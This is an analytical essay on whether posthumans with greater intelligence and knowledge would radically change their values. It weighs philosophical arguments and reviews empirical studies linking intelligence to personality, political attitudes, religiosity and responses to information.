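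Whether this would happen depends on how new the goods are. Bostrom imagines future music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, but someone who prefers it to Mozart still values music. The new goods would push music itself out of her top ten only if they were of a different kind from anything she now cares about. Examples are hard to give because these are supposed to be goods that we can't appreciate. Bostrom's closest example is romantic love, which young children can't understand, but people who fall in love don't usually stop caring about their friends, their health or the truth.

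Ammann has a more general reason for expecting people to gain values. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so everyone sometimes meets new situations towards which they have no attitude. When they form one, they acquire a value. Posthumans would presumably meet many more such situations than we do. A critic can reply that people judge new things by old values. Ammann discusses Garry, who comes to love poetry but may only ever have wanted pleasure and found another source of it. One way to tell is to ask whether he would still care about poetry if it stopped giving him pleasure. If he would, he has gained a value, but he hasn't lost any of his old ones.

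Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, is sure that radical enhancement would alter the standards people use to judge it, because enhanced people would have had different experiences. Having different experiences is not quite the same as being more intelligent or better informed. He also discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's worry that enhancement might serve some human values at the expense of others. People who expected to live for many centuries might fear death more and become less attached to the people and causes they love now. That could be a serious reordering of their values, but it would result from longer lives rather than from greater intelligence or knowledge.

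### How far reflection might carry people

Mill and Bostrom argue from the goods that people might discover. Forethought argues from how little people have reflected so far, and it compares moral reflection to a partly random walk to make that point.

How quickly the walkers separate depends on the kind of walk. If two people walk in straight lines whose directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 2.8 kilometres apart after a hundred miles. If each of them instead picks a new direction at random after every one-metre step, a walker's typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. It is about three metres after ten steps and about 400 metres after a hundred miles, which is roughly 161,000 steps.

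The analogy is mainly about divergence, but it also bears on how much values would change. If two people start together and finish 2.8 kilometres apart, at least one of them must have moved 1.4 kilometres or more. Similarly, if people who now share their values would end up with values very different from one another's, some of them must change a lot. But a large change doesn't imply divergence, because everyone could walk a long way to the same place.

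The best reply is that something may pull the walkers back, and even a weak pull would limit how far they get. Suppose that before each random step, a walker slips back 1% of the way towards her starting point. Within a few hundred steps, her typical distance from the start levels off at about seven metres and stays there however long she walks.

Human emotions might exert such a pull. Blackford doubts that humans share a rich set of values, but he thinks evolved emotional tendencies limit the norms any society can have. People throughout history have valued the survival of their societies, loved their children and felt some empathy for outsiders. People who reason further may keep returning to roughly the same concerns unless reasoning can weaken these feelings, in which case their values could change much more. We can't learn from the analogy whether reasoning can do this, because that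 depends on human psychology.

Forethought expects advanced technology to increase the spread, partly because people might take advice from AI systems with different personalities. Much of the increase would come from such outside influence or from deliberate self-modification, both of which the hypothesis excludes. But Forethought also describes a technology that could test the hypothesis directly. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and in different ways, and see what the simulations concluded.

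### Free parameters in ethics

People who make no mistakes might still disagree, because ethics contains what Forethought calls "free parameters", questions that facts and consistency don't settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want to maximize total happiness minus suffering, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had. People with other moral views have to decide what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides welfare, and how to trade one good against another. They may even need an exact mathematical function for, say, how much less value the thousandth beautiful forest adds than the first. Forethought sees no reason why people with different intuitions would settle on the same answers.

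Forethought cares about these details because it thinks the best futures are a very narrow target. If one utilitarian filled the galaxies with the wrong kind of brain, the other might think most of the possible value had been lost. But both want happiness for its own sake, and each could settle the question about brains without changing any of her ten most important values. So free parameters show how a small difference in values could lead to enormous disagreement about what to do with the universe, but not that anyone's values would change very much.

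People can also reflect in different ways. A person has to decide how to resolve conflicts among her preferences, how much weight to give intuition relative to simplicity, which arguments to accept, and how far from her present preferences she is willing to go. The last choice directly affects how much her values change. If she rejects any argument that she should stop loving her children, she limits how much reflection can change her values. If most people set such limits, their values might diverge in many details but remain close to where they started.

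Forethought describes a case in which reflection would cross such a limit. You want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else. If the same were true of your children and friends, your values would be thoroughly reordered. Forethought uses the case to show that people might ignore what their reflective selves recommend, and it doesn't estimate how many people would stop finding such partiality justified.

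### The dilemma between realism and antirealism

Forethought also argues that people are unlikely to converge on the right values and act on them, whether or not there are moral facts. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Antirealists believe there are no such facts.

If moral realism is true, Forethought thinks the correct morality would probably strike most people as very weird, or even alien. People who learned it might not be motivated to act on it. According to externalism, someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without becoming any less willing to steal. Many people seem to believe that they should give more to charity but don't. According to the rival view, internalism, moral beliefs always motivate to some degree. In that case, people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own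 interests.

The realist half of the dilemma bears on the size of the change, because someone who learned an alien moral truth and was moved by it might then want very different things. But this would happen to most people only if moral facts exist, are far from what people now want, and strongly motivate those who learn them, and if people are willing to learn them. Forethought itself doubts that we can count on people being moved. A realist could also hold that the moral truth is close to what kind and thoughtful people already believe.

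If antirealism is true, there are no moral facts to lead people to the same values. What people would value after reflection depends on their starting point and how they prefer to reflect, and Forethought thinks shared human preferences are far too vague to bring everyone to the same precise view. Antirealism is therefore a reason to expect divergence, but it gives less reason than realism to expect a large change, since it removes the possibility that people will be drawn to a moral truth foreign to their present values. MacAskill seems to expect something similar in his own case. He thinks the preferences he would have after reflection are much more likely to be close to present common sense if beings with different preferences would hardly converge than if many humans, aliens and AIs would converge.

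### Full information and the order of learning

Hubin argued that even one person might reach different values by equally sound routes. Other philosophers developed a similar idea while criticising full-information accounts of well-being, which hold roughly that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these accounts as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could survey all her possible lives and know what each would be like to live. She calls the imagined person with this knowledge an Ideal Advisor.

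Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, explains Rosati's two objections. One concerns a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To know fully how this makes her friends feel, her Ideal Advisor would need empathy, which the person herself may lack. The Advisor would then care about the friends' discomfort, but the person might not care what the Advisor wants. Similarly, a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him craves it.

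Rosati's conclusion concerns whether the Advisor has any authority, but the example also suggests that some knowledge brings new concerns. If a person can't fully understand another's pain without sympathising, a large enough gain in knowledge would change what she wants. However, it is doubtful that the knowledge causes this change, because a skilled torturer can know a lot about pain without feeling any sympathy. If the Advisor needs extra empathy before she can learn the remaining facts, the change may come from the empathy.

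Rosati also objects that the Advisor may be impossible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't alter your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity does, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. Only a certain sort of person can appreciate either life from the inside. An Advisor who fully appreciated both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality with which to prefer one. There might then be no answer to what a fully informed version of you would want. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the Advisor is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

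Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls these accounts "unworkable". One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limitations they remove help shape our ability to value things as we do. For example, a man with time for only three close friends may treasure them partly because he can't have more. Without that limit, friendship might mean something else to him. This would support the radical-change hypothesis if most of our important values depended on our limitations in the same way, but a dislike of pain, for instance, doesn't seem to depend on ignorance.

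In 1988, the American philosopher J. David Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. The same facts can be presented to someone in different words or pictures, and these might affect her desires differently. Telling her to think vividly about all the relevant facts doesn't settle which words or pictures she should use.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies these worries to minds far beyond the human range. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can't explain to him what is good about them. He would rather create a world of happy puppies. The galaxy-sized mind might have discovered something precious, or it might have gone wrong. Carlsmith doubts that anything determines which is true.

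In another of his examples, a novel containing no false statements or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether reading it would improve her values or be a kind of brainwashing. Reading every other book as well wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who read the novel first might end up with very different values from someone who read it last. Choosing the best order doesn't help either, since her judgement of what is best depends on the values she already has.

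Path dependence doesn't show that the change would be radical, because different routes can lead to different values without leading far from a person's present ones. Suppose a woman has ten values. Reading in one order would leave her with five of them and five new ones, while reading in another order would leave her with the other five and a different set of new ones. The two resulting lists would have nothing in common, yet either way she would have lost only five of her original values, one fewer than the six that count as radical. To predict radical change, one has to claim that most of the routes open to most people lead far from their present values.

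The routes would probably also lead to some of the same values. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves might disagree about many things while nearly all agreeing that it would be a mistake to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. Human values might remain broadly similar across the routes even if nothing fixed the details.

A further reply is that full information isn't necessary. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls the fully informed ideal untenable but defends a more modest theory, on which a person's welfare depends on the preferences she can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He argues that information comes in degrees and that how much she needs can vary with the choice she faces. The radical-change hypothesis doesn't require full information either, since it predicts what would happen if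 people learned and understood much more than they do now. Each person would learn in some particular order and end up wanting particular things, even if there is no answer to what an all-knowing version of that person would want.

### When something valued doesn't exist

A person can also learn that something she wants isn't there or isn't what she thought it was. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives everyday examples. A thirsty man wants to drink what is in a glass until he learns that it is poison. Someone wants to see a man hanged until she learns that he is the defence lawyer, not the accused. Both desires would vanish at once, but deeper ones would remain. The thirsty man would still be thirsty, and the other person would presumably still want the guilty party to hang. To support the hypothesis that values would change radically, the mistake has to be about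 something a person wants for its own sake.

Suppose a nun's two most important final values are serving God and being united with him after death. After years of study, she concludes there is no God. She now believes she can have neither, and this could affect her desires in several ways.

She might go on wanting both. If asked whether she would serve God if he existed, she would say yes without hesitating, and she might grieve for him as a widow grieves for her husband. In that case, her final values would have survived the change in her beliefs. Alternatively, she might realise that what she loved in God was perfect goodness, and that she can still love goodness and try to bring about more of it by looking after the sick. She would then describe her values differently, but they would have changed much less than her beliefs.

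Or the desires might fade altogether. Even if she imagined that God existed, she would no longer want to serve him. The change would barely count as radical if both values fell from the top of her list of ten to the bottom, and it would not count if only one did.

Discovering that there is no God doesn't determine which of these happens. She learns that a desire is hopeless, but people often keep desires they know are hopeless. The example also favours the hypothesis, since both of her most important values depend on a single disputed belief. Someone who mainly wants health, friends and freedom from pain would have to learn something much stranger. For example, if no self persists through time, the wish to survive may be impossible to fulfil. If nobody has free will, the wish to see wrongdoers get what they deserve may be impossible to fulfil too. Philosophers disagree about both claims,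 and even someone who accepted them could keep these desires, redirect them or lose them.

### The premises and their support

Each argument depends on a premise about how far people's values would move, and the support for these premises is mostly intuition, analogy or single examples.

| Argument | Premise it needs | Support beyond intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Competent judges and undiscovered goods | New goods would outrank or crowd out most of our present final values | Weak. Bostrom's studies show that people misjudge lives they haven't lived, but not that new goods displace old ones |
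| The random walk | Reflection carries people a long way, and nothing pulls them back | None for the size of the change. Forethought's historical cases mostly involve outside pressure |
| Free parameters | Open questions in ethics affect people's main values, and not only the details | None. Forethought's clearest example is about details |
| Moral realism | The moral truth is far from present values, and learning it would move people strongly | Philosophical argument only |
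| Full information and the order of learning | Most routes lead far from a person's present values | Imagined cases and everyday examples of chance influences |
| Things that don't exist | Most people's main values rest on false beliefs and would fade with them | Single examples, and Loeb's leave the deeper desire in place |

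## Comparisons between people of different intelligence

If greater intelligence changed what people want, the most intelligent people today might already want different things from everyone else. Psychologists have looked for such differences in personality, politics, religion and generosity. They usually give people an intelligence test and a questionnaire, then calculate the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that people who score higher on one don't tend to score higher or lower on the other. Most of the correlations they find are between about −0.2 and 0.2.

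A correlation of 0.2 means that people whose IQ is 15 points (one standard deviation) higher score on average 0.2 standard deviations higher on the trait. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average person with an IQ of 115 scores higher on the trait than 58% of the population. If you guessed that the stranger with the higher IQ in a random pair also scored higher on the trait, you would be right about 56% of the time, only a little better than tossing a coin.

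### Personality

Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined data on 162,636 people who had taken intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Of the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, openness had the largest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20. People high in openness are drawn to ideas, art and new experiences. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low, had a correlation of −0.09. An earlier meta-analysis that Anglim and colleagues cite found correlations near zero for the other three traits: 0.02 for extraversion, 0.00 for agreeableness and −0.04 for conscientiousness.

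*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports a very similar correlation between intelligence and neuroticism, −0.08, from 403,087 people. The correlation with depression was stronger, at −0.18. But these traits are mostly about how people feel, and someone can become less anxious without changing their values.

Openness comes closer to being a value, because someone high in openness may want to understand things for their own sake. Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, notes that Anglim's largest correlation between intelligence and any component of openness was 0.25, for interest in ideas. In Clearer Thinking's own sample, IQ and a broad measure of openness had a correlation of only 0.01.

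Intelligence and curiosity plausibly go together for two reasons. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, so a girl who finds mathematics easy may come to love it. Curious people also read and study more, which improves their scores on tests of knowledge. Anglim and colleagues found that openness was more closely related to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which suggests that curiosity accounts for at least part of the link. If talent also creates new interests, then intelligence can add to the things people want for their own sake. It needn't take anything away, since the girl who comes to love mathematics will probably still love her friends.

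### Politics, prejudice and religion

*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 67 samples containing 84,017 people and found a correlation of −0.20 between intelligence and right-wing attitudes. Across 23 samples containing 27,011 people, the correlation between intelligence and prejudice was −0.19. Adjusting for journals' possible preference for striking results weakened the correlation with right-wing attitudes to −0.15.

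The correlations behind these averages vary a lot. The correlation was −0.30 for authoritarianism, which combines submission to authority, attachment to tradition and hostility towards people who break with it. For conservatism it was only −0.13, and in one European sample of 1,946 men the more intelligent were more conservative. In the eight samples from outside North America and Europe, the average correlation between intelligence and right-wing attitudes was −0.14, but these samples included only 1,539 people and the margin of error included zero. If reasoning well led people to particular political values, the correlation should have the same direction in most societies. It should vary from place to place if intelligent people are just quicker to pick up the views that educated people around them admire. There is too little evidence from other continents to distinguish these explanations.

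The radical-change hypothesis covers knowing more as well as reasoning better, and Onraet and colleagues report separate correlations for different kinds of ability:

| Ability tested | Correlation with right-wing attitudes | Correlation with prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired knowledge | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Reasoning about new problems | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Short-term memory | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Of these three abilities, knowledge had the strongest relationship with both sets of attitudes. Long-term memory had an even stronger correlation with right-wing attitudes (−0.39), but that figure comes from only three samples totalling 690 people. Learning may affect people's politics more than reasoning does, but a test of knowledge also reflects people's schooling and the homes they grew up in. There is hardly any evidence about speed. In one sample of 100 people, those who were faster at simple mental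 tasks were more right-wing (a correlation of 0.20). In another, of 148 people, the faster ones were slightly less prejudiced.

It is hard to say how much of this concerns final values. Some questions in this kind of research do seem to concern what people care about, such as whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. Others are about means. For example, a common measure of egalitarianism includes the question of whether the country would have far fewer problems if wealth were more equal, which is about cause and effect.

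Religion raises the same difficulty. *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation* (Zuckerman, Li and colleagues, 2020) analysed 83 studies and found correlations of −0.20 to −0.23 between intelligence and religious belief. The link was clearer for belief than for behaviour such as going to church. The paper found no sign that education explained the link, but a preference for analytic over intuitive thinking explained part of it. In PsyPost's *Meta-analysis of 83 studies produces very strong evidence for a negative relationship* (2019), Zuckerman says that the evidence for these explanations isn't definitive, and that nobody knows whether the link holds outside Western societies, particularly in the Far East. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger, 2026) suggests that the strength of the link may depend on how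 well a test captures general intelligence, and on which Christian denomination people belong to.

These correlations between intelligence and religious belief don't show that more intelligent people want different things for their own sake, because an unbeliever may keep the values that religion once supported, like the nun who loses her faith.

Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure values more directly. The best known is the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate how important various aims are as guiding principles in their lives. Researchers could give it to people of very different intelligence and see whether they ranked these aims differently. Such a difference would be much closer to what the hypothesis predicts than a difference in party politics.

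### Patience, generosity and callousness

For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk and colleagues surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum in a year, adjusting the later amount after each answer. They measured willingness to take risks similarly, with choices between a sure payment and a gamble. To measure altruism, they asked people how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received the equivalent of 1,000 euros. The money was imaginary, but the researchers chose these questions because the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. People also rated their own patience, willingness to take risks and willingness to give.

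The survey asked people to rate their own mathematical ability on an 11-point scale, but didn't test their intelligence. Each extra point was associated with 0.028 standard deviations more patience, 0.046 more willingness to take risks and 0.044 more altruism. These figures imply differences of 0.28, 0.46 and 0.44 standard deviations between the bottom and top of the scale. The relationships had the same direction in almost every country, so they probably don't come from one culture or school system.

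But self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. According to a meta-analysis that Anglim and colleagues cite, self-rated and tested intelligence correlate at only about 0.33. People who rated their mathematics highly also said they were more trusting and more willing to return favours and take revenge. Able people may really be both kinder and more vengeful, but the same pattern could arise because some people give high numbers to most questions about themselves.

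Research on psychopathy, a combination of callousness, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour, provides better evidence on whether intelligence is related to concern for others. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy. More intelligent people scored slightly higher on the interpersonal side, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, but slightly lower on the emotional side, which includes a lack of remorse and empathy.

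The correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy is weak, so plenty of intelligent people could still be highly psychopathic. If both traits follow a bell curve, and "highly psychopathic" means scoring at least two standard deviations above average, then about 2.2% of people with an IQ of 100 would be highly psychopathic, compared with about 1.6% of people with an IQ of 130.

Studies don't consistently find that more intelligent people are more agreeable either. Agreeableness includes kindness and willingness to cooperate, and its meta-analytic correlation with intelligence is 0.00. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, tested 299 Spanish university students and found a correlation of −0.24, so the more able students tended to be less agreeable. That sample was small and 83% women, so the meta-analysis is a better guide.

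People can, then, be highly intelligent and care little about others, which counts against the idea that intelligence is enough to make someone care. A Kantian could answer that a brilliant psychopath is good at planning but not fully rational, using the distinction between intelligence and rationality that Chalmers noted. But in that case, raising a person's intelligence wouldn't guarantee the change in values that the Kantian expects from reason.

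### What exceptionally able people want

Most of these studies contain few people of very high ability. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the American psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, has followed people who did exceptionally well on a university-entrance mathematics test at about age 13. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell described the lives of 1,650 of them about four decades after the test. All had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, or at least 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

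These exceptionally able people had achieved a great deal. About 4% had tenure at major research universities, and together they held 681 patents. On average, the men gave more weight to full-time work, a high income and making an impact, while the women gave more weight to family, community and time for close relationships. People of average ability want these things too, and men and women in the general population differ in similar ways. So exceptional ability seems to have changed what this group could do much more than what they wanted.

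An important limitation of the survey is that participants rated aims the researchers already had in mind. If a few participants had developed a strange new passion that the list of ordinary life goals didn't cover, their answers might not have revealed it. A mathematics test at 13 also selects for one kind of ability, and for children whose parents or teachers thought to enter them.

*Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* compares the general population with members of Mensa, which admits people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. It reports initial evidence of personality differences, using a questionnaire that measures honesty and humility as well as the usual broad traits. But Mensa members chose to join, so they may differ from other equally intelligent people in how much they enjoy puzzles or care about being clever.

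### Separating intelligence from family and schooling

None of the correlations described so far shows that intelligence changed anyone's attitudes. A girl whose parents are both professors may do well on an intelligence test because of the genes she inherited and the books at home, and she may hold liberal views because she grew up hearing them. If many families are like hers, intelligence and liberalism will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

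Hodson and Busseri's *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* used two British data sets containing 15,874 people and found that those who scored lower on intelligence tests as children were more racist as adults. Because the tests came first, people's adult attitudes can't have affected their scores. But their families could have influenced both.

Schooling is harder to account for. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, and education may change their values through what they learn or through the company they keep. If the company is responsible, intelligence has only exposed them to social pressure, which the radical-change hypothesis excludes. Researchers can compare people with the same amount of schooling, but if intelligence changes values by helping people learn more at school, this will also hide part of the effect they are looking for.

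Comparing siblings removes many of the differences between families. Two sisters usually share parents, a neighbourhood and dinner-table conversations, so these can't explain why the more intelligent sister is also more liberal. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) compared siblings in more than 300 American families. The 619 sons and daughters took IQ tests at about age 15 and answered political questionnaires at about age 32. More than half were adopted, including 248 born in South Korea.

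In the whole sample, which included the parents, people whose IQ was one standard deviation higher were 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Among siblings, the difference was 0.26. A sibling whose IQ was 15 points higher was, on average, 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarian and 0.28 more socially liberal. Siblings showed no statistically significant difference in religiousness, though the questions were mainly about religious activities, which are less clearly related to intelligence than belief is. When Edwards and colleagues also took account of education and income, the difference on the combined scale was 0.23 and no longer statistically significant.

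Siblings still differ in ways that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as their friends and teachers, so Edwards and colleagues also used polygenic scores, which predict a trait from a person's DNA. To calculate a score, researchers estimate the tiny effect of each of many genetic variants, then add up the effects of the ones a person carries. Children inherit a random selection of their parents' variants, so siblings' scores differ by chance. If the sibling with the higher score for intelligence is reliably more liberal, a difference in upbringing can't be the original cause.

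The method works in four steps:

1. Measure how much IQ rises with the polygenic score. Suppose that one extra standard deviation of the score goes with 0.3 standard deviations more IQ.
2. Measure how much political attitudes change with the same score. Suppose that they move 0.15 standard deviations to the left.
3. Take account of the average of the two parents' scores, so that only the lottery between children of the same parents remains.
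4. Divide the political change by the IQ change. Here that gives 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5, so one standard deviation of IQ would move attitudes 0.5 standard deviations to the left.

The numbers in these steps are invented, but the actual estimate, 0.54, was close to the result. For authoritarianism, the estimate was −0.67. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) explains that the comparison within families matters because, in unrelated people, a polygenic score also reflects differences in ancestry, the tendency of similar people to marry each other, and the ways parents' genes affect the home they provide.

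The estimate of 0.54 is probably too high. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.91. If the true effect were 0.30, a sample of this size would have only a 40% chance of detecting it, and small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when luck has exaggerated the effect. Adjusting for education and income lowered the estimate to 0.38, with an interval that included zero.

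Polygenic scores are also weak measures of intelligence. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) used a newer and stronger score, which accounted for only 12% of the differences in cognitive ability among young adults. A deeper problem is that the division in the fourth step assumes that the variants affect politics only by affecting intelligence. Some of them might also make people more open to new experiences, and that openness might itself make people liberal. Edwards raises the same concern in PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*.

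Even with these problems, the sibling study is better evidence of causation than the correlations between unrelated people. The difference between siblings was three-quarters as large as the difference in the whole sample. Edwards and colleagues also cite an earlier study of about 700 Swedish siblings, in which the estimates were similar whether or not siblings were compared with each other. Intelligence probably makes people somewhat less authoritarian, at least in the societies studied.

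More intelligent people may be more conservative about the economy, so the change isn't a general move to the left. Edwards and colleagues found that more intelligent people were less fiscally conservative, but they cite a meta-analysis by Jedinger and Burger that found a correlation of 0.07 in the other direction. Views on taxes and government spending depend heavily on what people think the policies will do, so their relationship with intelligence may differ between countries and decades.

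A modest effect on authoritarianism also falls far short of radical change. Suppose a woman ranks her ten most important final values, and extra intelligence lowers obedience to authority from fifth to seventh. This reverses the order of two of the 45 pairs of values, whereas 15 would have to reverse for the change to count as radical.

### Extrapolating beyond the human range

Posthumans might be far more intelligent than anyone in these studies, so small effects could add up. If each additional standard deviation of intelligence goes with 0.2 standard deviations of openness, then posthumans 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would, on average, be four above it in openness. That is more open than all but about one person in 30,000. If several traits shifted by that much, the average posthuman would have a more unusual personality than almost anyone alive.

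Even this would not necessarily be a radical change, since moving one value from the bottom of a person's list of ten to the top would not qualify. But the change in a posthuman who had moved four standard deviations on many traits could easily qualify, so it matters whether the multiplication is justified.

The data don't support extending the line over 20 standard deviations, as the calculation does, because researchers have checked it over only about three. If the 84,017 people in Onraet's analysis of right-wing attitudes had been a random sample from a population in which intelligence is normally distributed, only about 113 would have been more than three standard deviations above the average, and only about three would have been more than four above it. Even the most intelligent of the eight billion people now alive would be only a little more than six above it.

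Over that narrow range, very different curves look almost the same. The table compares three hypothetical relationships between intelligence and a trait. All have the same slope near the average, but one continues in a straight line, one levels off and one gets steeper.

| Standard deviations above average intelligence | Trait if the line stays straight | Trait if it levels off | Trait if it accelerates |
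|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

At two standard deviations, the curves differ by at most about 0.03, which is less than the uncertainty about the slope. Onraet's confidence interval for right-wing attitudes ran from −0.23 to −0.17, so the predicted difference at two standard deviations could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.46. Someone who observed only living people therefore could not tell which curve was correct, even though the curves predict extremely different posthumans.

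It is also unclear what "20 standard deviations" means. An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, not how much intelligence she has in the way a scale shows her weight. A score of 160 means that about one person in 30,000 would do as well or better. A score 20 standard deviations above the average would be 400, and on a bell curve only about one person in 4 × 10⁸⁸ would reach it. No test could establish such a score by comparing people, so we can't say how much faster or better a mind would have to think to reach it. The questionnaires are limited too, because someone who strongly disagrees with every authoritarian statement can't score any lower, however much her values change after that.

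Height is a useful comparison because we can at least measure it properly. Taller men earn slightly more on average, and one standard deviation of men's height is about seven centimetres. A man 20 standard deviations above the average would be more than three metres tall. Multiplying the small pay advantage per standard deviation by 20 would be a poor way to predict his salary. He would have trouble with his heart and joints, and he might be unable to work or might earn a very high salary playing basketball.

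Differences between people also don't necessarily show how one person would change if she became more intelligent. Part of the correlation between intelligence and openness probably comes from curious people learning more. Giving someone a vastly better brain would not reproduce that part, because her curiosity would not have caused the improvement. The improvement might also affect her values through abilities that hardly vary among living people, such as holding an entire library in mind at once.

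For the same reason, a correlation of zero would not rule out radical change. A survey of four-year-olds would find no relationship between their test scores and a love of calculus, because none of them can do calculus, but some of them will love it at 20. If there are goods that no human mind can grasp, as Bostrom suspects, then even the cleverest living people can't want them, and comparisons between people would miss them. It is equally possible that there are no such goods, or that minds capable of grasping them would still care most about friendship, pleasure and knowledge. In all these cases, researchers would find the same small correlations today.

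## Experiments that give people information, arguments or time to think

An experiment can show what would happen to a person who learned more, which comparing people of different intelligence can't. Researchers randomly choose who receives facts, an argument or a chance to discuss an issue, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers must come from what one group received. The main weakness is that most of these experiments measure opinions about policies, which depend on what people believe as well as what they want.

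### Facts about inequality

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave about half of some 4,000 Americans an interactive online lesson. People typed in their household income and saw how many households earned more, and what they would be earning if economic growth since 1980 had been shared evenly. They also saw a graph showing that the economy had grown more slowly in periods when top tax rates were low, and read that only the largest 0.1% of estates pay the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. Everyone else answered the survey questions without the lesson.

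| Question | Answer without the lesson | Effect of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Is inequality a very serious problem? | 29% agree | +10 points |
| Has inequality increased? | 74% agree | +12 points |
| What average tax rate should the richest 1% pay? | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Should taxes on millionaires rise? | 74% agree | +5 points |
| Should the minimum wage rise? | 69% agree | +3 points |
| Should the estate tax rise? | 17% agree | +36 points |

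Apart from the estate tax, the lesson changed how people saw inequality much more than what they wanted done about it. Liberals and conservatives in the sample differed by about ten percentage points in the tax rate they wanted for the richest 1%, and the lesson changed the rate people wanted by less than one point. The lesson had no significant effect on support for food stamps or for a tax credit for low-paid workers.

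One reason is that few people trusted the government to fix the problem. Only 16% of those who hadn't taken the lesson said they could trust the government always or most of the time, and the lesson lowered this by three points. In a further experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues reminded people of lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. This made them less willing to support most programmes for the poor, although it didn't change how widespread they thought poverty and inequality were. In another experiment, people who saw exactly what such programmes provide to a poor family became more supportive of most of them. So someone could be very concerned about inequality and still oppose a policy because she didn't expect it to work.

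### Why a corrected mistake is not a changed value

Support for raising the estate tax tripled, the largest change in any policy view. But most people had been badly wrong about who pays it. In a follow-up survey, only 12% of those given no information picked the correct share of people whose estates pay the tax.

A shopkeeper might oppose the estate tax because he thinks it will take part of what he leaves his children. If he then learns that only one estate in a thousand pays it, he might want the tax to rise. He would still want to provide for his children, and he may always have thought that the very rich should pay more. His opinion of the tax can therefore reverse without any change in his final values.

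A researcher could test this by asking him, before and after the lesson, whether he would support an estate tax that fell on families like his own. If he says no both times, the lesson has corrected a mistake about the tax. If he says no before and yes afterwards, his values may have changed too, because the question told him both times who would pay. Kuziemko and colleagues didn't ask such a question, and most researchers who run experiments of this kind don't either.

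The same reasoning applies to the growing concern about inequality. Someone who learns that inequality is greater than they thought can see it as a more serious problem without caring more about equality.

*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) describes the standard economic theory, in which a person's choice depends on her preferences, her beliefs and the constraints on what she can do. In this theory, information affects the choice by changing her beliefs, including her beliefs about the constraints. This is an assumption, so it can't prove that information never changes preferences. But it does mean that before concluding an experiment has changed people's values, we should check whether a change in their beliefs would explain the result.

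Kuziemko and colleagues ran an experiment that partly separates the effect of facts from the effect of their presentation. Some people read four dry sentences about who pays the estate tax. Others saw a slide that had a picture of a mansion and said the tax could help "level the playing field". The dry sentences raised the share who knew the right answer by 38 points, and the slide raised it by 32. But the dry sentences raised support for a higher tax by only 11 points, while the slide raised it by 29. Most of the slide's effect therefore came from something other than knowing how few people pay. The picture may have reminded people that they already disliked inherited privilege, which would change their opinion of the tax without giving them a new value.

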